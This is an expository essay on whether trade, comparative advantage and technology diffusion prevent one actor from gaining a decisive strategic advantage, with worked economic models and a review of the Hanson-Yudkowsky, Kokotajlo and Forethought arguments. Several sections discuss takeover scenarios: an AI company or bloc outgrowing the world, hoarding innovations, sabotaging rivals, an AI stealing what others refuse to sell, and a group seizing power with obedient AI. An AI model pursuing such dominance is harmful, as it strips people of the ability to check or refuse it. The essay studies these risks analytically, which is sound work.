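# Whether trade and the spread of technology keep power divided among advanced civilizations

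## The question and the ideas it rests on

One of several powerful actors may pull so far ahead that the rest can no longer resist it. Whether trade and the spread of technology prevent this is a question in economics and in the study of humanity's long-term future, and most people who have debated it had artificial intelligence in mind. One side holds that power stays divided because a specialized world economy produces far more than any member could alone, and because inventions spread to rivals. The other side holds that AI could make growth self-reinforcing, in which case a small lead might widen until one actor controls nearly everything. The actors may be companies or states on Earth or, further off, space colonies and alien civilizations within reach of one another.

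### Divided and undivided power

The usual word for undivided power is "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. People inside a singleton may still pursue their own goals, as they do in a liberal state.

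Under this definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization could reach it. Two singletons could both exist if they were too far apart ever to affect each other. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several independent actors hold enough power that none can dictate to the rest. They need not be equals, and one may be much richer than the others as long as the others can still refuse its demands.

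A lead big enough to end the division of power is called a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has one chapter on the idea and another on multipolar scenarios. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the book's definition, by which an actor has this advantage when its technology and other assets are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor might reach that position through arms, wealth or some invention.

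Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study for the research organization RAND, added a narrower term. A decisive economic advantage is a regime in which an early lead in AI raises the leader's productivity and income, which fund a further lead, and the follower's options shrink until, barring a large outside shock, no policy open to it can restore the balance in time to matter. Because the definition depends on the direction of change, a leader could have this advantage while the gap was still small.

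### Comparative advantage

An actor that is better than everyone else at everything can still gain from trade. Economists have argued this since the early nineteenth century, and a small example shows why.

Suppose a strong economy needs one day of labour to make a machine and one day to grow a tonne of grain, while a weak economy needs ten days for a machine and two for a tonne of grain. The weak economy is worse at both. But the strong economy gives up one tonne of grain for each machine it makes, while the weak economy gives up five. For each tonne of grain, the weak economy gives up only a fifth of a machine, while the strong economy gives up a whole one. The weak economy therefore has a comparative advantage in grain, because it gives up less than its partner to produce it.

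Suppose that without outside trade (autarky), each economy splits its days evenly between the two goods. Once they trade at two tonnes of grain per machine, the weak economy grows only grain, producing 60 tonnes and selling 24 of them for 12 machines. The strong economy spends 78 days on machines and 42 on grain.

| | Machines | Grain (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong economy, alone | 60 | 60 |
| Strong economy, trading | 66 | 66 |
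| Weak economy, alone | 6 | 30 |
| Weak economy, trading | 12 | 36 |

Both sides end up with more of each good, though nobody has worked longer or invented anything. The extra amounts are the gains from trade. Any price between one and five tonnes per machine would leave both sides better off, and the price determines which side gets the larger share of the gains.

In this example, trade makes the strong economy only a tenth richer, so an actor that cared more about its lead than its income might give up trade. Real economies exchange thousands of goods, some of which only one country knows how to make, so isolation can reduce income by far more than a tenth. The example also assumes that the weak economy keeps its land and labour, and leaves out the possibility that the strong economy takes the grain by force.

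### Growth, diffusion and hoarding

How much a lead matters in the long run depends on the kind of growth. Under exponential growth, an economy grows by the same percentage every year, so two economies growing at the same rate keep their relative sizes. Forethought's example is the United States, whose output is about eight times that of the United Kingdom. If both grow at the same steady rate, US output will still be about eight times as large a century later.

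Superexponential growth is growth whose rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought expects it because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the work that people do, would let an economy turn output into more labour, which would then produce more output. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy eight times as large as another also grows eight times as fast. When the larger economy has doubled once, it is 15 times as large as the smaller one. It is 29 times as large after its second doubling and 57 times after its third, by which time the smaller economy has grown by about an eighth.

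That result assumes that the two neither trade nor learn from each other. It also assumes the acceleration in growth, which Forethought notes most economists do not expect AGI to cause. Still, growth has sped up before. Robin Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) estimates that the world economy doubled roughly every 200,000 years before agriculture, every 1,000 years from then until the industrial revolution, and every 15 years in the past century or so.

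Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventor to others through sale, imitation, leaks, spying or the movement of skilled people. It lets a follower quickly copy what the leader took years to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. Hoarding is the opposite policy, in which the inventor uses an innovation but neither sells nor publishes it.

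### How the dispute arose

Hanson first posted his thoughts on autarky to a mailing list in September 1999. He had noticed that in many visions of the future, from space colonies to self-copying factories, some small part of the economy becomes independent of the rest. In one, which he called the "local singularity", sudden advances let a small group grow big enough to take over everything. Hanson doubted this would happen, because advances in one part of the world economy depend on advances in all the others.

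The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him within days in *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (1999). They were discussing the assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds things atom by atom. Yudkowsky thought the smallest actor capable of a sudden takeover would be a small country or a very large corporate laboratory, and more likely a large country. A small laboratory might manage it only if AI could already do part of the design work.

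By 2008 the discussion centred on AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated "foom", their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly, in a long exchange of blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who had planned a similar cycle of improvement and whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

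One case proves little about machines that can redesign themselves, and Yudkowsky did not concede. Hanson's list of factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest was more useful for what followed. The gap widens when past wins make the next win easier and when resources are easy to seize and defend. It narrows when competitors need inputs from one another, when information leaks and when they share standards. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added several, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. Hanson adopted many of the additions, so they had much the same list, but they disagreed about how much each item would matter once AI did the inventing.

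Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what could settle the question. In *Foom Debate, Again*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson pointed out that only three events in the last few million years had suddenly and permanently raised growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains were spread more evenly than the time before. Hanson also quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that everyone in such arguments has a favourite analogy and retreats to it.

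Bostrom's 2014 book contains the best-known version of the idea that one project could run away from the rest. He wrote that without extensive collaboration beforehand, an intelligence explosion (rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, and a singleton would follow. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that everyone else is also trying to innovate, and asked how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could do it faster than all of them together. A project that isolated itself would keep its discoveries from others, but it would also lose the income from selling them.

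*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), argues that one project could come to dominate even if many innovations are shared. In his toy model, every project can use all published innovations plus those it has hoarded itself. The project with the largest hoard is ahead of each rival, even though its rivals together invent more, and its lead over the next-best project grows. If progress also ran ten to a hundred times faster than in the industrial revolution, a lead of four months to three years could be as much of an advantage as a thirty-year lead was then. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would gain the ability to dominate in such a world. His argument depends heavily on the assumption that leaks and spying would not speed up along with everything else, and he said he was not very confident of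 it.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned from studying laboratories to studying whole economies. Forethought tentatively concluded that the leading AI country could probably outgrow all the others without attacking anyone, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Sytsma modelled two blocs under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, the bloc that started behind caught up, and in others a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion could produce that dominance, but ordinary reinvestment of profits could also be enough.

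### Three candidates and three claims

Over these years the supposed winner has changed from a machine in a basement to an alliance of states, and arguments against one may not apply to another.

A single AI project starts with very little of the world's wealth and would have to gain a great deal very fast, under a government that could shut it down. But it is small and well coordinated, and Kokotajlo is surely right that technology leaks more from whole economies than from single projects. Forethought thinks it unlikely, though "surprisingly plausible", that one company could outgrow the world. The company would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before its rivals matched its AI.

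A state has an army and can forbid exports. But the United States, the largest economy, produces only about a quarter of world output, and by Forethought's reasoning a country needs to produce more than half to outgrow the others if they trade among themselves. American firms also compete to sell abroad, which spreads their technology.

The United States and its allies together produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they may already be large enough to outgrow the rest of the world. Their difficulty would be staying united. Forethought imagines a hundred equal parties, 51 of which form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 might then do the same to their partners. Even a dominant bloc would not be a singleton as long as its members could still defy one another.

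People who expect power to stay divided often treat three separate claims as one: that a lead will not compound, that a leader will not use its lead to dominate, and that a divided world will stay divided. The spread of technology is mainly relevant to the first claim. Comparative advantage is more relevant to the second, because it gives even a very strong actor a reason to trade with weaker ones. But it does not imply that the gap between them will stay the same, since both can profit from every exchange while one grows faster than the other.

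Sytsma and Kokotajlo both distinguish the capacity to dominate from the will to do so. Kokotajlo imagines a project that could take over the world but chooses to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects. In that scenario the project's lead has compounded, and whether the world is still multipolar depends on whether the United Nations could say no to the project.

The strongest claim is that a divided world will stay divided. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and several of the routes he described don't require a runaway leader. Bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and that trend might continue. A terrible war might build support for a world government, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Cultures might come to accept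 the same values. All this is extrapolation and opinion, and Bostrom presented it as such. It is harder to dismiss his suggestion that, with good enough surveillance and control over minds, a singleton might be able to suppress every internal challenge forever. If so, a divided world has to get through every crisis without forming a singleton, because the first one to form could be permanent.

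## Trade theory: what an actor loses by going it alone

Comparative advantage gives even a very strong actor a reason to trade. The strength of that reason depends on how much poorer the actor would be without trade, which economists can estimate with a short formula. The formula gives a loss of a few per cent for a large bloc of states, but the loss would be crippling for a single AI project that buys nearly everything it uses. Robin Hanson's argument that no small group can pull far ahead of the rest of the world economy therefore applies much more strongly to a company than to an alliance. Even a company might avoid this loss if AI could replace its suppliers.

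### Hanson's case against isolation

Hanson started from biology, where a cell makes most of what it needs and a human body needs little more than food, water, air and some warmth. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that could look after themselves. People have since given up that independence, and a factory now buys parts from distant suppliers, who buy their materials from elsewhere. The shipping is worth its cost because specialists who work near one another get better at their speciality. Hanson suspected that human intuition has not caught up with this change, which would explain why futurists so often imagine self-sufficiency.

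His case against a runaway project follows from this. Wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour, so a group that leaves it becomes poorer. Innovation depends on the same division of labour. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, for example, but as the world gets richer it can afford to spend more on the problem. An isolated group would have to pay for such work alone and do without other people's new improvements, so Hanson doubted that it could out-innovate everyone else combined. As historical evidence, he cited the slower growth of smaller regions when regions had little contact.

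A group could escape this only with a technology that was powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else and autonomous, meaning that progress in it depended only on earlier progress in the same area. Hanson wrote in 2001 that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints the passage, which describes a small team whose AI, within days or months, becomes better than the rest of the world at innovating or stealing. Hanson gave fifteen reasons, each a line at most, to doubt that this would happen. Several concern AI research, where he thought the overall design of a system had made only a modest difference in sixty years and better algorithms had mostly followed better hardware. Others extend his earlier point about small insights to brains, cities and economies,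 which all work well because of many good details. When a reader complained that the works Hanson cited did not support such strong statements, Muehlhauser agreed. The scenario also includes stealing, and a division of labour does not protect against an AI that can steal what others refuse to sell it.

Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built a single program that could pass for a human in conversation. That forecast now looks wrong, since a single language model can translate, write programs and discuss law. But the owners of these models still depend on a long chain of specialized suppliers for chips, and they buy electricity and buildings from others. The economic part of Hanson's argument rests only on this dependence, so it can hold even if the programs are very general.

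A more serious difficulty is that a project can hoard without isolating itself, as in Kokotajlo's toy model. It can buy chips, read every published paper and sell the use of a tool without revealing how the tool works. Hanson may be right that an isolated project could not out-innovate the world, but his point hardly applies to a project that takes in more than it gives out. It would apply if suppliers and other researchers stopped dealing with hoarders, or if a government cut the project off.

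### Two pictures of growth

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what limits progress. One view is that the main limit is how well individual people can think, so machines that think better would make growth take off. The other is that growth comes from a large network of tools, industries and people, and human thinking is only one part of it. In that case better thinking would help, but mines, power stations and machine tools would soon become the limit.

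History since the last ice age fits the second picture quite well. Human brains have not grown in 20,000 years, and some earlier people had larger ones, yet people can now do far more together. If engines and telecommunications had vanished in 1950, cleverness alone would not have kept the economy growing while people rebuilt them. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, yet world economic growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

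The slowdown is weak evidence, since population growth slowed as well. A machine that is superb at arithmetic still needs people to do the rest of the job, but an AI that could do every job would not, so past experience with computers may be a poor guide to it. The second picture seems most useful for showing what an isolated AI would find difficult. Such an AI could perhaps do its own research, but it would also have to reproduce a great deal of physical industry.

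### What limits specialization

If wealth comes from specialization, the loss from going it alone depends on how large an economy has to be to get most of the benefit. Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits specialization, which suggests that leaving the world market is always costly. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) argues that other limits usually matter more.

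In their model, making a good requires a very large number of tasks, and a team of *n* identical workers divides the tasks equally. In a larger team each worker has fewer tasks and can spend more time learning each one, so output per worker rises with *n*. But larger teams also have more shirking, more misunderstandings and more members who can hold up the work to demand a bigger share. If *K* stands for the productivity that comes from general knowledge, and *c* for the level of coordination costs, net output per worker is

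*y* = *K n*^*a* − *c n*^*b*

where *b* is larger than *a*, so that the costs of a bigger team eventually outrun the benefits. Output per worker is highest when

*n* = (*aK* / *bc*)^(1/(*b* − *a*))

For example, if *a* is one half and *b* is 1, doubling *K* or halving the coordination costs makes the best team four times as large.

This helps explain why specialization increases as knowledge grows. Probably no more than 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with more than 75% of American physicians when Becker and Murphy wrote. It also explains why a big city has many paediatricians with almost the same skills. If the size of the market were the only limit on specialization, each would specialize in a different childhood disease.

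This supports Hanson's argument only in part. An economy with more knowledge, or with AI that makes coordination easier, should divide its labour more finely, so each worker or firm should depend on more of the others. However, the best size for a team may still be much smaller than the world. An actor that contains the whole team, with several specialists of every kind, can leave the world economy without losing much of the benefit of specialization. A bloc that produces half of the world's output has many people in nearly every profession, whereas an AI laboratory has only a handful of professions.

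### The size of the loss

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many standard models of trade lead to the same formula for the share of real income that a country would lose in autarky:

loss = 1 − *d*^(1/*e*)

Here *d* is the share of an actor's spending that goes to its own goods. The trade elasticity, *e*, measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and home goods. If foreign goods become 1% more expensive relative to home goods, the ratio of spending on foreign goods to spending on home goods falls by *e*%.

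We can derive the formula by supposing that import prices rise gradually until nobody buys imports. In a country with *d* = 0.9 and *e* = 5, imports are a tenth of spending, so a 1% rise in their price raises the cost of living by 0.1%. The ratio of foreign to home spending falls by 5%, which raises the home share by about 0.5%, from 0.9 to roughly 0.9045. The percentage rise in the cost of living is therefore one fifth, or 1/*e*, of the percentage rise in the home share.

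This relation holds at every later step too. If imports have a share *m* of spending, a rise of *x* per cent in their price raises the cost of living by *mx* per cent and the home share by *mex* per cent, so the percentage rise in the cost of living is always 1/*e* of the rise in the home share. By the time the country reaches autarky, its home share has grown from *d* to 1, a factor of 1/*d*, so its cost of living has grown by a factor of (1/*d*)^(1/*e*). The same income now buys only *d*^(1/*e*) of what it used to, a loss of 1 − *d*^(1/*e*).

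Arkolakis and colleagues found that the same formula applies whether the gains come from a wider choice of goods, differences in technology or the growth of the best firms. Their result relies on some strong assumptions, including balanced trade, a single factor of production (labour) and an elasticity that stays the same however little a country imports.

| Share of spending on own goods | Loss if *e* = 2 | Loss if *e* = 5 | Loss if *e* = 10 |
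|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 60% | 37% |

The middle column is the most realistic. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) takes 5 as the median estimate of the elasticity and calculates that autarky would cost the United States 1.7% of its income. The country spent only about 8% of its money on imports. Belgium, with an import share above 30%, would lose 7.7%.

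A bloc would have a higher home share than its members separately, because trade among them counts as home spending. The top row is therefore a fair guide to a large bloc as well as to the United States. The middle row describes a country somewhat more open than Belgium.

The bottom row stands for a single AI project that buys 99% of what it uses. It is only an illustration, because 99% is far outside the range of the countries from which economists estimate the elasticity. The formula implies that such a project would keep 40% of its real income if it were cut off from the world. The true result would surely be worse, because a data centre without electricity produces nothing.

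*The Economics of Tariffs* (Ossa and Redding, 2026) describes trade as working like an improvement in production technology. This suggests judging an actor's loss by how much its own technology would have to improve to make up for it. The bloc, with a loss of 2%, would need an improvement of about 2%. An actor with a loss of 60% would have to become two and a half times as productive. At 3% growth a year, that would take about 31 years, while the bloc would recover in less than nine months.

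AI might shorten both periods. An economy that doubled every year would make up for even the 60% loss in sixteen months. But this assumes that isolation doesn't affect the growth rate, which Hanson denied. The formula compares income levels and leaves out most of his point about innovation. Evidence on that point is thin. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare cite one study in which competition from Chinese imports led European firms to innovate more, and another in which it led American firms to innovate less. A bloc with most of the world's good laboratories would probably lose only a little by being cut off from the rest, while a lone project would be cut off from nearly all of them.

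An actor that wants to dominate also cares how much the other side loses. Suppose a bloc produces 60 units of output and the rest of the world 40, and each sells 6 units to the other. Imports are 10% of spending for the bloc and 15% for the rest. If trade stops and the elasticity is 5, the bloc loses about 2% and the rest about 3%, so the bloc's relative lead grows slightly. The bloc might do better by restricting trade without ending it. As Ossa and Redding note, a large country can use tariffs to get better prices from its partners, although everyone may end up poorer if all countries do this.

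### Essential inputs and sudden breaks

The loss of 1.7% for the United States seems too low to many economists. One reason is that the simple formula uses a single elasticity for all goods, as if a country could replace any import about equally well. *Why Trade Matters After All* (Ossa 2012) points out that imports in the average industry matter little, but those in some industries are critical to the whole economy.

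Suppose, for example, that a country spends 95% of its money on ordinary goods, of which it makes 92% itself, with an elasticity of 5. It spends the other 5% on a special good, of which it makes half itself, with an elasticity of 1. Its overall home share is 0.9, so the simple formula gives a loss of 2%. If the country keeps spending the same share of its income on each kind of good, the correct figure is about 5%, and the special good accounts for more than two-thirds of that. If nothing could replace the special good, the country would also lose everything made with it.

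Real estimates change in the same direction. In the models that Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare review, the American loss rises from 1.8% with one sector to 4.4% with many sectors, and to 8.3% when firms also use imported parts and materials. Even these models leave out natural resources such as oil, which a country may find very hard to do without if it has no supply of its own. The United States has most of what it needs, but a bloc might lack some mineral or the machines for making advanced chips.

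The loss is also larger in the first years. According to *The long and short run of trade elasticities* (2023), estimates of the elasticity only settle seven to ten years after a change in tariffs. Before that, the elasticity is lower because buyers are still looking for new suppliers and firms are still building new plants. If it were 2 for the first few years, a country with a home share of 0.9 would lose 5% instead of 2%. The long-run figure might therefore be irrelevant if AI decides the race within a few years.

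The argument that trade keeps power divided still fails for a large, well-supplied bloc. An 8% loss of income is a bad recession, and states have accepted much worse in wartime. Trade would restrain such a bloc mainly if outsiders controlled something it could not soon replace. The essential inputs it needs are therefore a better guide to that restraint than the total value of its trade.

### A system that replaces its suppliers

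In his published exchange with Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that today's toolmakers depend on others, and gave this as a reason why no computer company had ever taken over the world. A firm that improves its software still has to buy chips and power, and it cannot apply its improvements to things that other firms make. He thought that even a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not have let the Soviet Union conquer everyone, because the computer could not make more computers.

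He replied to Hanson that some machines might not have this limitation. His example was a "nanofactory", which, like the assembler, would build things from atoms, including copies of itself and solar cells for its own power. Its owner would need only raw materials. In the trade formula, *d* would then be close to 1 for an actor of any size, so the loss from autarky would be close to zero.

Such a machine would also make short leads more dangerous. At present, someone who demonstrates a battery that is 50% better has to wait for a new factory before it makes much difference. With nanofactories, a rival might have the new battery in all its weapons within minutes. Yudkowsky also added uploads, software copies of human brains that could do research. If these ran ten thousand times as fast as a person, a lead of fifty minutes would be worth nearly a year of work. He used the story to show why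 competition becomes less stable as machines take over more of their own production, though he did not think events would unfold this way.

Hanson had already given part of an answer by arguing that factories and other physical manufacturing capital accounted for only about 5% of output, so making them very cheap would not by itself transform an economy. To run a whole supply chain in one box, a nanofactory would also have to handle quality control, waste and errors without human help, which would take AI far better than any that existed then. That was a good objection to nanotechnology on its own, but it is weaker against a leader in AI, who would be closest to having the AI a nanofactory needs.

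In the later debate, Hanson made the separate point that production can be fully automatic without being local. One group might automate mining and another chipmaking, and each would still buy from the other. Yudkowsky answered that although sending information costs almost nothing, a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own general-purpose processor rather than sending them to distant specialists. He admitted that this proved nothing about factories. Computing has since moved somewhat towards Hanson's view, because people now send their hardest questions to AI models on specialized chips in distant data centres.

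I find it hard to see automation alone deciding the matter.

The loss from going it alone depends on how much more it costs to make everything in one place than to buy from specialists, and nobody knows how large that difference would be for advanced robots. It probably shrinks gradually. Yudkowsky himself expected human operators to handle larger and larger systems before some of those systems had no operators at all, which would give rivals time to notice that a project was buying less and less from outside.

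### Whether a leader would sell what it knows

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also asked why the leading country is not already far ahead of the rest if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge spreads between countries, which also helped China grow so fast. Genes do not spread between species this way, so chimpanzees could not acquire the ones that made early humans cleverer, and they kept falling further behind.

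Advanced AIs might resemble countries or species in how easily they share innovations. At one extreme, Yudkowsky imagined a few secretive projects whose AIs differ so much in design that one cannot use what another has learned and would find it easier to relearn everything from the original data. A seven-day lead could then become a very large one. At the other extreme, many similar AIs trade improvements, and an inventor earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, just as a novelist earns more by selling a book to thousands of readers than by keeping it private.

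He leaned towards the first extreme, mainly because he expected the gains from self-improvement to be so large that other factors would hardly matter. But he acknowledged that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, which made the second extreme more credible to him.

Yudkowsky's strongest point against Hanson is that no rational inventor would sell a secret for a billion dollars if keeping it for five seconds were enough to take over the world. He called the five-second case implausible, but the reasoning also applies to longer periods. An inventor does better to keep a discovery secret if they can exploit it fully before anyone else finds it. Exploiting it usually takes chips, laboratories and factories, so a project that still depends on suppliers has more reason to sell than one that has replaced them.

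### Whether copied skills leave a reason to trade

AI might also weaken the case for specialization. In Becker and Murphy's model, workers start out identical and become different because learning takes time, so each does better by learning a few things well. The forum post *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that AIs may not face this constraint. An AI that has mastered contract law could pass the relevant weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to another AI, which would have the skill at once.

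If that were true of every skill, a larger team would no longer know more per member than a smaller one, and by Becker and Murphy's reasoning the best team would have one member. Likewise, in the earlier example of machines and grain, if the weak economy could copy everything that made the strong one productive, both would give up one tonne of grain per machine, and no trading price would leave both better off.

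But skills are easiest to copy between AIs of the same design, and therefore within one company or bloc. Rivals with incompatible systems, or with secrets to protect, would still have different skills and could sell each other services. Somebody also has to pay for the training that produces a skill, and selling copies is an obvious way to recover the cost.

Other differences have little to do with skill. Land, minerals and sunlight are unevenly spread, and copying a program does not move power stations or chip factories. Computing time also remains scarce, because a processor drafting a contract cannot design a drug at the same time. But scarcity alone gives two actors no reason to trade if both would give up the same amount of one service to provide the other.

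Fixed costs can make trade worthwhile even between identical actors. Suppose two AI economies each have 120 days of work available and want equal amounts of two goods. A plant for either good takes 20 days to build, and each unit then takes one day to make. An economy that builds both plants has 80 days left and makes 40 units of each good. If each economy builds only one plant, for a different good, it makes 100 units and swaps half of them, so both end up with 50 units of each good, or 25% more.

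This gain shrinks as the actors grow. With 1,200 days each, the two economies would have 580 units of each good alone and 590 with trade, a difference of less than 2%. In practice, fixed costs can be enormous, as with a factory for advanced chips, so an actor may have to be very large before it can ignore them. A leader could also keep trading while it built its own plants and secured its own minerals, and stop only when it had little to lose.

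## Growth models: when a lead compounds and when imitation closes it

A large bloc would lose only a few per cent of its income by leaving world trade. Whether it would then outgrow the rest of the world depends on how growth works, which several researchers have studied with small models. In all of these models, a lead widens if progress builds on itself faster than followers can copy it. But progress means different things in different models, and some of the most striking results follow almost directly from the numbers assumed.

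### When bigger economies grow faster

Forethought bases its case for a runaway country on one equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k Y*₀ *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is an economy's initial output, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets how strongly output raises the growth rate, which at any moment is *k* times current output.

Suppose *k* is 1/600 and two economies, with outputs of 60 and 40, neither trade with nor copy each other. They start out growing at 10% and 6.7% a year. After nine years the larger one produces 600 and the smaller one 100, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 6. A year later the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so some physical limit must have stopped this growth by then.

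The smaller economy follows the same path five years late, reaching 60 in year 5 and 600 in year 14. A five-year delay leaves a much larger gap in output when growth is fast. Forethought thinks output would at some stage have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output. It thinks doublings within weeks may be possible near the limits of technology.

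### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries do trade, and a group of countries that trade freely grows more like one large economy. A leader with a quarter of world output can therefore fall behind if it leaves the group. If the other three quarters form a trading bloc without it and *k* is again 1/600, the bloc's output grows from 75 to 600 in seven years, while the leader's grows from 25 to 35. The leader's share of world output falls from 25% to less than 6%.

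This is why a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold around the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's also rose eightfold, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from a tiny share, and an eightfold gain is surely harder for an economy that already produces a quarter of world output.

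An actor with more than half could preserve its lead while still trading, by threatening to leave and then accepting only deals that kept it ahead.

The equation treats output as a single good, but no country can make every essential product. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-printing machines to produce advanced chips on its own. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have most of the world's output and could still outgrow the others. A gradual withdrawal from trade seems more likely than a sudden one. If output were doubling every week, a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for dominance.

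How long a leader takes to recover from ending trade depends heavily on when it does so. Under the same equation, an economy that falls from 60 to 20 also grows more slowly and needs 20 years to get back to 60, while one that falls from 6,000 to 2,000 recovers in about ten weeks. Rebuilding a known industry is probably quicker than this, but a leader would still do best to keep trading until growth was very fast, and its technology would keep spreading in the meantime.

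It also matters whether both sides lose the same share of their output when trade ends. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, and the others' fell by half, from 40 to 20, the two sides would be equal. The side that controls the essential inputs could therefore eliminate a considerable lead by ending trade.

### Imitation

Forethought finds imitation the most convincing objection. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance rose with thinking time. According to Forethought, that announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Buyers can also train a new model on the output of one they have paid to use, or take apart a robot they have bought.

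Suppose we add imitation to the equation, and it closes a fixed percentage of the gap each year, where the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two economies. The economy of 60 at first grows 3.3 percentage points faster than the economy of 40, and closing about 8% of the gap each year cancels this difference. But once both have grown tenfold, to 600 and 400, the difference in growth is 33 points, and imitation has to close the gap ten times as fast to hold the ratio steady. Imitation at a constant rate could therefore keep a lead from growing for decades and then become too slow to do so.

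Trade in AI services should speed up imitation. Advanced AI would supply a great deal of thinking, which is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials. Most of these are outside the United States. Forethought expects German workers to make robots with German machines, using instructions from American AI systems. The robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the business, German firms might keep most of the profit. An American company with no competitors could charge monopoly prices and perhaps buy up the factories over time.

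A government could forbid such sales, but its own companies would become poorer and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors. Forethought can imagine two groups doing it anyway. One is a small group that has seized power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy. The other is a bloc of the United States and its allies, which might try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending existing controls on chip exports.

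Members of such a bloc would have to worry that some of them might later do the same to the others. Forethought suggests that they might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises. It puts more weight on a shared ideology, which a breakaway group might lack, and on a government's power to stop part of its country from breaking away. The last reason applies only to a state, so a bloc would need the ideology or the promises, and nobody has yet shown how AI could make a promise between states binding.

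The resulting conditions are demanding. The leader must produce more than half of world output, be willing to lose income for a while, coordinate well internally and work hard to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought is confident about the growth argument but openly unsure whether anyone could meet the last condition.

### A company against the world

A single company would find it easier to keep secrets and to refuse trades that help its rivals, but its small size would be a disadvantage. In Forethought's scenario, the company gains a monopoly on the best AI by being the first to automate its research. It might protect the monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's thinking, adjusted for quality, but very few of the world's factories, machines and power stations.

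The world's stock of such physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If its machines can build copies of themselves every month, nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought thinks that is unlikely right after AGI, when it expects physical capital to take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

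The essay later rated the company's chances somewhat higher. It now argues that the relevant AI is the one that exists after a burst of software improvement, which may be far better at designing machines than the first AGI was. Even so, the company needs a long monopoly and very fast machine-building at the same time. It also needs suppliers, and a firm with a near-monopoly on some vital machine could demand a large part of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with the second-best AI company. A government would also have obvious reasons to step in once a private firm was building more industry than most countries have.

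### Hoarded innovations

Suppose that three projects in Kokotajlo's toy model make 10, 9 and 8 innovations a year and each hoards half of them. After four years they have published 54 between them and hoarded 20, 18 and 16. Each can use the published innovations and its own hoard, which gives the leader 74, the second project 72 and the third 70. Hoarding has put the leader slightly ahead, although its rivals together made 68 innovations to its 40.

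The leading project is only about 40 days ahead, though. It has 2 more innovations than the second project, which gains the use of 18 a year, counting its own secrets and everything published.

The model leaves out feedback. Kokotajlo expected that if projects with more innovations invent faster, the gap would grow even bigger very quickly. He thought a project could keep its secrets long enough for this to matter, since AI companies can go years without a profit if investors or a parent company fund them.

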